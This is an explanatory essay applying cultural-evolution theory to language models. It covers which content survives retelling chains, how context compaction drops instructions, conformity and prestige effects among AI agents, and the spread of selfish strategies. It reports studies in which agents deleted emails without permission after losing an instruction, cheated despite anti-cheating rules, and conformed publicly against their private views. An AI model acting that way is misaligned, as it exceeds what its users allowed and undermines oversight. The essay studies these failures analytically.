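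## Content bias: which messages survive retelling

A content bias is a tendency to keep or adopt a trait because of its content. In the neutral model, a message's content has no effect on whether people copy it. A woman who repeats a rumour about poisoned sweets because it frightens her shows a content bias. If a man repeats a dull remark only because his doctor made it, he is influenced by the source instead. Researchers can isolate content bias by giving every participant the same unsigned text, so that nobody has a reason to prefer one source over another.

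Small biases compound over many retellings, as small losses of fidelity do. Suppose each person who retells a story keeps 95 per cent of its frightening details and 90 per cent of its pleasant ones. After ten retellings, about 60 per cent of the frightening details remain, but only about 35 per cent of the pleasant ones.

### Transmission chains with people

Researchers usually measure content bias with a transmission chain, an experiment in which each participant passes on what the previous one produced, as in the telephone game. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett made the method famous with his 1932 book *Remembering*, which described his earlier experiments in which English participants retold a Native American story called "The War of the Ghosts". *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the story became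 shorter and more like the stories these participants already knew. One participant turned the ghosts into a tribe named "Ghosts".

*Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023) draws on five later experiments that counted which details survived retelling. People retained negative events better than positive ones, threats better than other information about a product, and relationships between people better than facts about one person or the weather. Over a whole chain they also favoured details that fit gender stereotypes, although details that broke the stereotype survived better in the early steps. In creation myths written for one experiment, they favoured counterintuitive details about living things, such as hairs that turn into spiders. The usual explanation is that human attention and memory evolved to favour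 such information, because overlooking a danger does more harm than overlooking something pleasant.

Retelling doesn't always make a message worse. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games. Each player had two lives and left a message for the next player, and the chains improved about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. But players can test advice by playing the game, while someone who hears a moral rule usually can't test it this way, so a mistake in the rule is harder to notice.

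### The first test on a language model

Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave material from the five human studies to the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. They asked it to summarise each story, make it shorter and omit information if necessary, then gave it its own summary with the same request. These chains normally had three steps, and each experiment had five chains. Human coders checked which pieces of the original information remained after each step.

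ChatGPT's biases matched the human ones in all five experiments. The table gives the estimated difference in the share of information it kept.

| What ChatGPT favoured | Example | Less favoured | Advantage, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | A wife cooks for a dinner with her husband's boss | She goes out for drinks with friends | 6 |
| Negative events | A passenger sits near a man with a nasty cold | She gets a seat in business class | 12 |
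| Social information | A student has an affair with a professor | The student oversleeps and misses a lecture | 32 |
| Threats | A shoe's strap can sprain an ankle | The shoe's fabric may smell | 52 |
| Negative, social or biologically counterintuitive details in myths | Hairs from a character's chin become spiders | Other details | 8 |

ChatGPT also tended to interpret ambiguous details negatively. For instance, a man who took an old woman's bag could have been helping her or robbing her.

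A language model has no evolved fear of danger, so Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute its biases to its training text. People had already preferred and passed on threatening, negative and social stories, so these are common in the books and web pages the model learned from. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the training text. ChatGPT's biases also differed slightly from people's. It favoured gossip over other social information, which people had not done, and it favoured stereotypes from the first retelling.

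The researchers used only one prompt, and that version of ChatGPT has long since been replaced. Most of the loss happened in the first summary, and the story changed little after that, so the biases did not keep compounding as they do in the calculation above.

Breithaupt and colleagues compared people with a version of ChatGPT on 116 stories, each retold three times. Both were given the same instructions to retell the story in their own words. About 55 to 60 per cent of the concepts in each human retelling were new, whereas ChatGPT shortened the story once and then mostly repeated itself. In one story, neighbours avoid a lonely man's talk about politics by telling him they have work to do. ChatGPT wrote that they "decline due to work", which turned an excuse into a fact. It also used "not" and other negations about half as often as people did.

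Readers found the retold stories about as happy or sad as the originals, whether people or ChatGPT had retold them. This seems to conflict with a bias towards negative details. The methods may explain the difference, since Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted only original details that survived, while Breithaupt and colleagues had readers rate the whole story, including details added in the retelling.

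### A hundred retellings by a newer model

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains with Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model. They told each agent to share the important parts of a text with the next AI agent. Every agent started with an empty context and saw only the latest version. After 100 retellings, a final agent rewrote the message for a human reader. They ran 100 chains for each text.

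One text was a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate libraries, in which the researchers had marked 26 pieces of information. On average, 8.8 of these survived, and the article shrank to about 50 words. Most of the loss came in the first 20 retellings. The name of the city survived in every chain, but dates survived only 35 per cent of the time and the council's vote 30 per cent. Hedges, such as the warning that costs were "likely to increase", had disappeared from half the chains after a single retelling. Some loss was inevitable because the model was told to give only the important parts. The order in which details disappeared is more informative because it shows what the model treated as unimportant.

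Another text set out three views on how organisations should handle personal data and said that each involved trade-offs. By the end, an average of 0.9 of the three views remained, judging by keywords, and only 59 per cent of the texts still mentioned trade-offs. Instructions to the reader, such as "ensure" and "prioritize", became almost three times as common. The disagreement between people had become a list of things to consider, though the texts still did not argue strongly for one side.

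How much of an argument survives also depends on what else is in the message. In a text on whether a university should host a controversial speaker, the argument about the university's reputation kept 38 per cent of its key ideas when agents passed it on alone, but 15 per cent when it appeared with three other arguments. The free-speech argument kept 18 per cent alone and 27 per cent in the mixed text. Across two topics, arguments that the researchers expected people to find persuasive kept 25 per cent of their ideas in mixed texts, compared with 14 per cent for the rest. Arguments for and against the proposals survived about equally well.

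To test emotions, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five posts about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, each dominated by a different feeling. An AI judge chose which of the five feelings best described each retelling.

| Original emotion | Still dominant after 100 retellings | Still dominant after the version for human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
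| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

The post expressing disgust, which condemned the old employer in moral terms, most often became hopeful. The judge had to choose one of five emotions, so it may have labelled some bland texts as hopeful. Anger and anxiety survived 100 retellings between machines, but a single request to write for a person then removed much of both. The imagined audience can therefore matter more than the number of retellings.

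The researchers also showed original and retold texts to about 200 people for each kind of content. Readers of the retold library article answered 42 per cent of factual questions correctly, compared with 81 per cent for readers of the original. Only 1 per cent of those who read the retold version could identify the councillor who had opposed the plan. For texts about artificial sweeteners, however, readers rated the retold versions as more credible, whether the original had been too cautious or too confident. Readers did find the retold text about the campus speaker much less fair to both sides (an average of 4.5 out of 7, compared with 6.5 for the original) and the retold emotional posts less genuine. Support for the library plan and for hosting the speaker hardly differed between versions.

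### What happens to rules

A norm can spread through text only if it survives retelling. An agent given the rule "Delete a customer's files only after she confirms in writing, because we once destroyed evidence that a court needed" might pass on only the parts it considers important and write "Delete customers' files when they ask." This version keeps the action but drops the safeguard and the reason for it. Losing an exception can also make a rule too strict, as when "Never share medical records except with the patient's doctor" becomes "Never share medical records." Without the reason for a rule, a later agent cannot work out what is missing.

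The closest tests come from agents that summarise their own work. When an agent's context is nearly full, its software often has the model write a summary, then deletes the rest of the context so the agent continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, works like a transmission chain in which an agent retells its own instructions. The experiments measure whether instructions survive and sometimes whether agents follow them, but they don't measure values.

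Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, asked agents to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out 0.9 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.9, even though the software included an instruction to keep constraints. Once a summary omitted a rule, the next one could not recover it. Part of the increase may come from differences in which models were included in the later averages, since some needed many more summaries than others. The lost rules did not explain why agents began to cheat, because the cheating started before the first summary.

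They also examined 44 real sessions between people and coding agents. Summaries lost 6 per cent of the instructions about what to build, 36 per cent of those about how to work, and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. An agent can work out what it was building from its files, but those files often don't record what it was told not to do.

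Such losses can change behaviour. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction it deleted emails without permission in 30, and in 28 of these the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction only reduced the number to 13, so other changes in the summary probably mattered too.

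In their wider tests, summaries kept only 17 per cent of such instructions on average. Instructions about how to reach an answer were lost most often. Calling an instruction important helped but did not reliably preserve it. A separate small model that read the user's messages and kept a list of instructions preserved more than 90 per cent. Values may be harder to protect this way than commands. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) reports that software that restored rules by looking for commands closed only about half the gap, because some rules are written as plain statements, such as "Customer data stays in Europe".

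In *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025), researchers asked models to identify and keep the morally loaded words when summarizing news articles, and readers judged that these summaries preserved the articles' moral framing better. But the models summarized each article only once, rather than passing it along a chain. None of these experiments passed a moral principle from agent to agent and then tested how the last agent acted on it. The idea that exceptions and reasons disappear first is therefore an inference from experiments with news articles and work instructions.

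### Whether these biases are simply human

If models only reflected the biases in human text, their retelling chains should resemble human ones. The 2023 results mostly did. In the 2026 results, disgust nearly disappeared, which looks unlike human retelling, since Breithaupt and colleagues cite a study in which Americans retold disgusting stories especially faithfully. However, that study used different material, and Ghafouri and Ferrara had only one disgusted post. They suspect that training models to be helpful and harmless suppresses morally charged negative feelings, but they did not compare Gemini with a version that lacked this training.

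*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) made such a comparison for rude and hostile language. This language quickly disappeared in chains of 50 retellings with all six models tested. Fine-tuning seemed to strengthen the tendency in the two models that were tested both with and without it. But the versions without fine-tuning also ended up with little hostile language, so safety training cannot be the whole cause. This result is compatible with a bias towards threats, because a warning about a dangerous shoe can be polite.

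Models also differ from one another, which a single set of human biases would not explain. Texts grew shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini, though OpenAI made both. In the experiment on rules against cheating, GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.7 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5. Claude ran at its highest reasoning setting and the GPT models at a medium one, which may explain part of the gap.

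People who retell a story also differ from one another, so one person's habits may offset another's. A chain of copies of the same model applies the same bias each time, and the effect may not be visible at first. In one of Perez and colleagues' comparisons, Mistral-7B's text was less hostile than Llama3-8B's after one retelling, but after nine, Llama3-8B's was much less hostile. A developer who wanted to limit hostility in a long chain would have chosen the wrong model after testing only one retelling.

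## Conformity, prestige and success: whom AI agents copy

A trait can also spread because of who has it, regardless of its content. Conformity bias means adopting the majority's trait more often than its share of the population would predict. Prestige bias means copying people others defer to, and success bias means copying people who visibly did well. Suppose a newcomer to a fishing village is buying a net. She shows conformity bias if she buys the kind most boats use, prestige bias if she buys the kind used by the man everybody asks for advice, and success bias if she buys the kind used by the boat with the biggest catch.

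### Why people copy selectively

Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book gave a standard equation for conformity. If p is the share of the population with a trait, its share after one round of learning is

p' = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where D, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the bias. The last factor is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. With D = 0.3, a 60 per cent majority becomes 61.4 per cent after one round and about 83 per cent after ten. A trait that only 1 per cent of people have loses almost 30 per cent of its holders in a single round, however useful it is. With D = 0, the shares stay the same on average, which is the proportional copying of the neutral model.

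If every learner looks at three random people and copies what at least two of them do, this equation holds exactly with D = 1. If 30 per cent of learners do this and the rest copy one random person, D is 0.3.

Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd argued in 1998 that natural selection would favour conformity under a wide range of conditions. When many people have each learned something about which option is better, the most common choice combines what they know, and a newcomer can benefit by copying it instead of repeating their trials.

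In 2001, Henrich and Francisco Gil-White offered a different reason for prestige bias. Novices find it hard to judge skill, but they can easily see whom others listen to. Skilled people attract attention and favours from those who want to learn from them, and newcomers can use this deference to decide whom to copy. Henrich and Gil-White distinguished prestige, which exists only where others defer freely, from dominance, where people defer out of fear.

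Learners with a success bias copy whoever succeeds, without depending on anyone else's opinion, but they seldom know which of that person's habits caused the success. A young footballer who copies a champion may adopt his haircut as well as his training.

### How closely models follow a majority

Measuring conformity in this sense requires varying the size of the majority and recording how often a learner joins it. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia did this with groups of language model agents in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; later version in *Science Advances*, 2026). The agents chose between two meaningless labels, such as "k" and "z". At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of all the others with their current labels and picked its own. The agents had no memory of earlier steps, and the researchers repeatedly swapped the labels at random to cancel out any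 bias toward either one.

For nine of the ten models, the chance of picking the first label was close to

P = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the first label's share minus the second's, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The researchers call β the majority force. If β is zero, the agent is equally likely to choose either label. With β = 3.75, the formula predicts agreement times much like those of GPT-4 Turbo, and it gives an agent that sees a 60 per cent majority an 82 per cent chance of joining it.

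That is far stronger than the conformity in Boyd and Richerson's equation. Near an even split, the new curve has a slope of β, while theirs has a slope of 1 + D/2, which can't exceed 1.5. Agents would produce a slope of about 3.75 if each looked at 21 random others, instead of three, and joined the majority.

The majority force usually weakened as groups grew. In the researchers' theory, a group of N agents reaches full agreement quickly only if β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of N. Llama 3 70B met this condition in groups of up to about 30, GPT-4o up to about 80 and GPT-4 Turbo up to about 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still met it easily at 1,000, the largest size tested. The more capable models conformed more, though all of these models are now old. The trait was a pure convention, since no agent had any reason to prefer either "k" or "z".

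Models do have leanings on many real questions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran the same kind of experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions on social and political topics. They added a term, h, for the model's own leaning:

P = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

A leaning of h = 0.2 has the same effect as a 20-point lead for the model's preferred side. The result also depends on where the group starts. When 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B were evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved towards self-identification. When 90 per cent of them started with biological sex classification, the group ended up supporting it in almost every run. But on "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels", the model's leaning decided the result wherever the group started.

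The formula predicts how strong a leaning must be to overcome an opposing majority. With β = 2, the threshold is about 0.27, so a majority can persist indefinitely against a leaning of 0.2 but not one of 0.3. By this calculation, opposing majorities could persist for about 60 per cent of the opinion pairs with Gemini and 30 per cent with ChatGPT. Temporary pressure can also have a lasting effect. The researchers added 35 agents with fixed answers to the group of 50 and later removed them. On the question about gender, the group kept the opinion those agents had pushed it towards.

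The researchers call such a group misaligned, meaning only that it holds the opposite opinion from the one it reaches when it starts evenly split. That opinion need not be harmful. The agents only named the opinion they supported, and nobody tested whether the group's opinion changed what the agents did.

### What agreement with a wrong group measures

Most research on conformity in language models follows the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s. Asch had people match the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer, and they went along with the actors on about a third of those trials. This is evidence of social influence, but not of conformity bias as cultural evolutionists define it, which is a tendency to copy the majority more often than its share of the group would predict. When everyone else gives the same answer, a person who copied someone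 at random would always give it too, and Asch's participants gave it much less often than that. An experiment can distinguish conformity from proportional copying only if the members of the group disagree with each other.

Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, used groups of both kinds. They showed 12 open models pictures of lines, colours or dots. For each model, they kept only the pictures it always judged correctly by itself, then added wrong answers from other "participants". In most models, the chance of a wrong answer kept rising as the number of participants grew to ten, and in some a wrong answer became nearly certain. In a few of the larger models, the chance levelled off after three or four participants, as it does in people.

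In the mixed groups, which the researchers report for one Qwen model, the effect was much weaker when just 20 per cent of the participants were right, and it almost vanished when half were. An agent that copied a random participant would then have been wrong half the time, so the model was evidently combining the participants' answers with what it saw in the picture. Models were more likely to follow the group when the pictures were harder.

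Newer models also follow a group, but only if they find its answer plausible. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to fill in a missing word in a sentence. They repeated each question 100 times to measure how often a model chose each word. They then gave the model a choice of words and told it that every other participant had picked the one it chose less often.

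When the group used a word that the model sometimes wrote anyway, the model chose it 22 percentage points more often with one other participant and 49 points more often with ten. Most of the increase came with the first five. A word that the model had never written, but that gave the sentence nearly the same meaning, gained 30 points with ten participants, but a word that gave it a very different meaning gained nothing. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could therefore move a model a long way through a series of small, plausible steps, though they did not test this.

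Agents sometimes follow a group in public while disagreeing in private. Most of the models that Bellina and colleagues tested conformed more when told that other participants would see their answers. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes groups in which 80 per cent of agents privately opposed a view but many went along with it in conversation. Removing an instruction to fit in reduced conformity by only 14 percentage points on average. When asked privately how many others were opposed, agents underestimated the share by 14 to 38 percentage points. A new agent that read only the conversation would learn a norm that most of the group rejected.

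### Why the wiki agents looked less conformist

On the German wiki, De Marzo and colleagues measured how strongly an agent's wording followed the wording on the page and found slopes between 0.79 and 0.94, which is close to proportional copying. From the laboratory results, one would expect much steeper slopes from OpenAI's 2026 agents, since more capable models usually conformed more.

Randomness in the models' output probably doesn't explain the difference. In the experiments with meaningless labels, changing the setting that controls randomness from 0.2 to 1.0 had no substantial effect on the curve.

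The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. In the laboratory, an agent saw a list of everybody's choices and only had to make its own. On the wiki, an agent was also looking up statistics and writing messages, and probably gave little thought to whether to write "R4" or "#4". If it reused one of the examples it had just read, it would on average use each form in proportion to how often that form appeared. Conformity requires something like counting, which agents may do only when someone asks them to choose.

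Proportional averages can also hide individual conformity. Suppose each agent switches to a form once its share of the page exceeds that agent's threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. If "R4" makes up 60 per cent of the examples on a page, 60 per cent of agents will write "R4". The average is then exactly proportional, even though each agent switches abruptly at its threshold. Agents that share weights would need different contexts to have such different thresholds. But the measured slopes also combine several pairs of words, and the agents' habits differed from pair to pair, so averaging across pairs could hide conformity in the same way.

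Researchers could test both explanations by giving many agents the same page of mixed examples. Half would vote on which form to use, and half would write a message that needed one of the forms. If the task matters, the voters should follow the majority much more closely than the writers. If thresholds matter, repeated runs with identical contexts should nearly always produce the same choice.

### When a majority is worth following

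Henrich and Boyd's argument for conformity depends on people making mistakes independently. Suppose seven people each have a 60 per cent chance of getting a yes-or-no question right. If they answer independently and all agree, their answer is right about 94 per cent of the time. Seven copies of an equally accurate model that always gives the same answer are still right only 60 per cent of the time, because their agreement adds no information.

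Real copies are usually much closer to the second case, since even 30 copies of one model counted as fewer than two independent agents. Conformity that makes sense among people is therefore mostly a mistake among copies, at least when the aim is to find the right answer, though it can still help settle conventions.

Conformity also reduces the independence that makes a majority worth copying. If the first three agents solve a problem themselves and the next 97 copy the majority, the hundredth agent sees a nearly unanimous group, even though only three agents worked on the problem.

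A well-designed agent would thus give less weight to agreement among its own copies than to agreement among different models or people, but the best evidence suggests that models tend to do the opposite.

### Group labels and AI-written text

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open models questions on perception, science and logic, along with seven identical wrong answers from other participants. They varied what they told the model about itself and the others. In one version, they put the model in a Blue group and the other participants in either Blue or Green. The percentages in the table show how often a model gave up its own answer for the others' wrong one.

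| Who gave the wrong answer | Models followed it |
|---|---|
| Participants with no label | 13.3% |
| The model's own colour group | 16.4% |
| The other colour group | 4.2% |
| AI assistants, in a study that also included humans | 17.4% |
| Humans, in the same study | 11.8% |
| Models from the same family | 16.4% |
| GPT models, which were never from the same family | 6.9% |

The differences from unlabelled participants are statistically significant for every group except humans and models from the same family. But ten of the 12 models followed their own family more than they followed unlabelled participants, even though models from the same family are among the most likely to make the same mistakes. People in a 1990 study showed a similar but much larger effect, going along with 58 per cent of their own group's wrong answers and 8 per cent of the other group's.

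One dissenter greatly reduces conformity in people, but in these models a dissenter who gave the right answer made no difference if it belonged to the same group as the majority. When the majority came from the model's own group and the dissenter from the other, the model followed the wrong answer even more often, in 21.4 per cent of cases. These results conflict with Bellina and colleagues' finding that a few correct answers weaken a group's influence. One study used text questions and the other used pictures, and it isn't clear which result is more typical. Asking models to reason before answering halved conformity to unlabelled participants, to 6.7 per cent, and removed most of the effects of group labels.

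Models can also favour text by other models without knowing who wrote it. Walter Laurito and colleagues, in a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, had language models choose between products, academic papers and films, each described by either a person or a language model. The models tended to choose the option with the AI-written description. Since they were judging the text, this is a content bias rather than a bias about whom to copy. It could still help traits spread between models, because an agent that prefers AI-written advice will more often adopt what other models recommend.

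Neither result is evidence of prestige bias, because a label such as "Blue" or "AI assistant" identifies who resembles the learner. Cultural evolutionists treat copying similar people as a separate bias. A teenager may copy other teenagers' slang without thinking any of them is an expert.

Group labels may also have less effect when agents' own rewards are at stake. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups handed out points over ten rounds. When agents could only divide ten points between others, the labels changed their decisions by a median of about 6 points across 12 models. When they could also keep points for themselves, the effect fell to about 2 points, and how agents had treated one another in earlier rounds became important.

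### Experts and seniors

Expert titles are closer to prestige, and models respond to them strongly. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions and told them that up to nine friends, experts or other language models all agreed on an answer. That answer was right half the time, whatever the source. On questions about a passage of text, the models agreed with nine wrong experts 36.5 per cent of the time, but with nine wrong language models only 16 per cent of the time. On moral questions, the figures were 63.9 and 38.7 per cent. Influence does not explain many of the wrong moral answers, because the models got 13 to 38 per cent of these questions wrong without any advice. "Friends" had about as much influence as other language models.

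When one expert and one language model disagreed, the models being tested seldom changed their original answers. If they did change them, they moved to the expert's side in 81 to 95 per cent of cases. When a friend replaced the expert, they more often sided with the language model.

Bellina and colleagues likewise found that models followed scientists, judges and policemen more than unlabelled participants, and followed children and chatbots less. The chatbot result seems to contradict Soffer and colleagues, whose models followed AI assistants more than unlabelled participants. One possible reason is that Soffer and colleagues reminded each model that it was also an AI assistant.

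Status titles also affect how often copies of the same model defer to each other. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had two copies of GPT-4.1-nano rate movie reviews, compare ratings and then keep or revise them. The copy he called a "junior trainee" moved towards its partner's rating in 59 per cent of trials, while the "senior expert and team leader" did so in 24 per cent. When Barkett paired this model with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and gave the weaker one the senior title, both deferred about 75 per cent of the time. A weaker model may simply change its answers more readily, so this result need not mean that either model recognised its partner's ability.

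In all of these experiments, the researchers assigned the titles, and nobody had freely deferred to the supposed experts. People often earn their titles through such deference, as when a hospital promotes a surgeon whom her colleagues already consult. Trusting "a domain expert" is therefore reasonable for a model trained on human writing, where the title usually goes with knowledge. But any agent can call itself an expert in a message, and the models in these experiments couldn't check such claims. A team leader's title that a developer writes into an agent's instructions is more like organisational rank than prestige.

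An agent can also lead a group without the others choosing to follow it. In naming games, agents interact repeatedly and try to agree on a name for something. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that when different models played together, the stronger model's name took over. Models tend to repeat the name that is most common in their memory, and larger models do so more consistently. The stronger model's name may therefore win because that model keeps using it more consistently, rather than because the others treat the model as an authority.

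Researchers could test for prestige bias by picking an agent at random to be the most consulted, then showing newcomers whom other agents had consulted but not how good the advice was. If the newcomers also went to the most consulted agent, they would be following prestige alone.

### When people copy AI

People don't automatically imitate AI systems. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), groups of people and AI agents worked towards a shared description. People were less likely to adopt an expression if they believed it came from an AI, and more likely to adopt it if it was close to what the group was already saying. As the proportion of agents rose, the group's expressions became more alike, which strengthened the pressure to conform. AI agents can therefore change how people speak even without prestige, provided there are enough of them to shape what counts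 as normal.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reviews mixed evidence on whether people find several AI systems that agree more convincing than one. In some experiments, several AI characters that shared a participant's identity made people more willing to donate, or changed how they weighed evidence on social issues. But one study suggested that people see AI as a search tool and don't treat agreement between systems as a sign that an answer is reliable. People are largely right to discount agreement if the systems are copies of one model. Professional Go players who copied AlphaGo had better evidence than agreement, because they could see that its moves won games.

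### Copying whoever did best

Models don't always identify the more successful of two sources. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) showed eight models from 2023 and 2024 ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes. One of the two was right 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. They then asked each model to bet $100 on the better predictor.

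A learner with a pure success bias would choose the human and the algorithm equally often, since each was the better predictor in half the trials. For predictions of students' performance, the models chose the algorithm 69.9 per cent of the time. For diagnoses of heart disease, they chose it 52.8 per cent of the time and the human 34.6 per cent, with no clear choice in the rest. Yet when asked directly, all eight models expressed more trust in human experts. At least for models of that age, stated trust is therefore a poor predictor of whom a model will follow.

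Other researchers have built success bias into simulations to see what it spreads. In an early example from 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents repeatedly decide how much to give to others, with each recipient getting more than the giver lost. The agents that earned the most survived into the next generation, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended up cooperating much more than groups of GPT-4o agents. Developers have since replaced both models, but the experiment showed that the same rule for copying success can lead to different norms in different models.

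The simulation of 512 users in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* is larger and newer. Each user picks one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes, collective or selfish. The researchers had already asked each model to write hundreds of strategies under instructions such as "altruistic" or "opportunistic". After some games, each user compares results with a random peer and switches to the peer's model and attitude with probability

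1/(1 + e^(−(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

where πⱼ is the peer's payoff and πᵢ the user's own, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If they did equally well, the probability is 50 per cent. If the peer did as well as possible and the user as badly as possible, it is 73 per cent.

With only two options, A and B, this rule changes A's share on average to

p' = p + p(1 − p) tanh((π_A − π_B)/2)

where π_A and π_B are the average payoffs of the two options. If A earns 0.1 more, its share rises from 50 to about 51.2 per cent in one round. Conformity helps whichever trait is already common, whereas this rule can make a rare trait common if it pays. Small advantages also have plenty of time to add up, since the simulation ran for 2,000 rounds.

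The users played three games. In the public goods game, players choose whether to pay into a fund that doubles the money and shares it equally. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the players contribute, and any further contributions are wasted. In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that runs out if too many take too much. The table shows how common the collective attitude was at the end and how well the group did, from the worst possible total (0 per cent) to the best (100 per cent).

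| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Group result, groups of 4 | Group result, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Selfish users dominated all three games in large groups. One reason, in the public goods game, is that a player who contributes 1 unit gets back 2/n units in a group of n, and so loses 0.5 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. Small groups also differ more from one another. Some groups of four consist entirely of collective users by chance, and these users do so well that others imitate them, but this almost never happens in a group of 64. In the collective risk game, collective users often contributed more than the group needed, which let selfish users benefit without contributing.

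Success bias therefore spreads whatever benefits the person who has it, even if it leaves everyone worse off. These results are more relevant to values than most evidence on copying, because the strategies involved choices that harmed others. But the attitude that spread was an instruction from the user, and the model's weights never changed. A user who copied a peer's attitude also received a new strategy written under that instruction, rather than the peer's successful strategy.

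The researchers assumed the imitation rule rather than measuring it in real users. The results depended on how strongly users favoured success, though larger groups carried more risk of a bad outcome under every setting they tried. The simulation also leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, either of which could keep people with an assistant that earns them less.

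## Attraction and selection: two explanations of what AI systems converge on

Conformity, prestige and success biases affect whom a learner copies, but they spread a trait only if the learner ends up with roughly the same trait as the person she copied. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued in 1996 that such close copying is the exception. In his view, people rebuild an idea from what they see and hear, filling the gaps with whatever they find easy to understand or remember. Different people therefore tend to change an idea in the same direction, towards a form that Sperber called an attractor.

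Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, give the example of sharecropping in Illinois, where farmers pay for land with part of the crop. Nearly all contracts either split the crop equally or give the landowner two thirds. Simple ratios may be attractors, since few people could remember a split of 1.38 to 3.13. But simplicity doesn't explain why some communities use one ratio and some the other, even though land quality varies a lot within each community. Perhaps attraction narrowed the options to two, and each community settled on one through selection, as farmers copied their more successful neighbours.

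The same question arises if thousands of agents exchange messages for a month and end up with the same rule about when to mislead a customer. If the agents preferred to copy that rule, an operator could counter it by changing what they forward or what earns them rewards. If they kept rewriting other rules into that one, the cause would be in their weights, and the rule would return each time the operator removed it.

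### The premises and the reply

Sperber and two other anthropologists, Scott Atran and Pascal Boyer, drew three conclusions about models of selection from their account of how people learn.

| Premise | Conclusion about selection | Henrich and Boyd's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas shade into one another and are rarely separate units | Models with distinct traits don't fit culture | Strong attractors sort ideas into distinct types |
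| People copy one another inaccurately | Selective copying cannot keep a tradition stable | A population can preserve what individuals copy badly |
| People transform what they learn | Selective copying cannot build up improvements | Improvements can build up under plausible conditions |

Henrich and Boyd accept the premises for the sake of argument but deny that the conclusions follow. They also point out that 19 of the 38 models in Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book already describe traits that vary continuously, with any amount of copying error.

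Their first model can be illustrated with beliefs about the moon, where each person's belief is a number x from 0 ("the moon is a conscious being") to 1 ("the moon is a big rock"). Mixtures are possible, such as the belief that physics moves the moon while its colour expresses its mood, but people find them odd. A learner who observes someone's belief infers one closer to 0 if the observed value is below 0.6, and closer to 1 if it is above 0.6. In the simulation, each inference halves the distance to 0 or 1. Learners are also slightly more likely to learn from people with a higher x, with a probability proportional to 1 + 0.05x.

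After five rounds, beliefs have covered 97 per cent of the distance to one end or the other. The share p of people who think the moon is a rock then changes each round by

Δp = p(w₁ − w̄)/w̄

where w₁ is how often others copy these people and w̄ is the average for everyone. This is the standard equation for selection between distinct types, and it takes p all the way to 1. With an advantage of 5 per cent, p needs about 69 rounds to rise from 40 to 95 per cent. The strong force therefore finishes its work early, and the weak one determines the result, unless the population is so small or the advantage so slight that drift decides. The argument does need at least two attractors. If there is only one, everybody ends up there whatever selection favours.

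To illustrate the second reply, suppose a learner misreads a neighbour's belief 20 per cent of the time. If she observes five neighbours who share a belief and adopts whichever belief seems most common among them, she gets it wrong only 5.8 per cent of the time. The lower error rate holds only if her errors are independent, which is less likely for a language model. The third reply resembles Henrich's account of Tasmanian tools, in which the few learners who surpass their teacher make up for the many who fall short.

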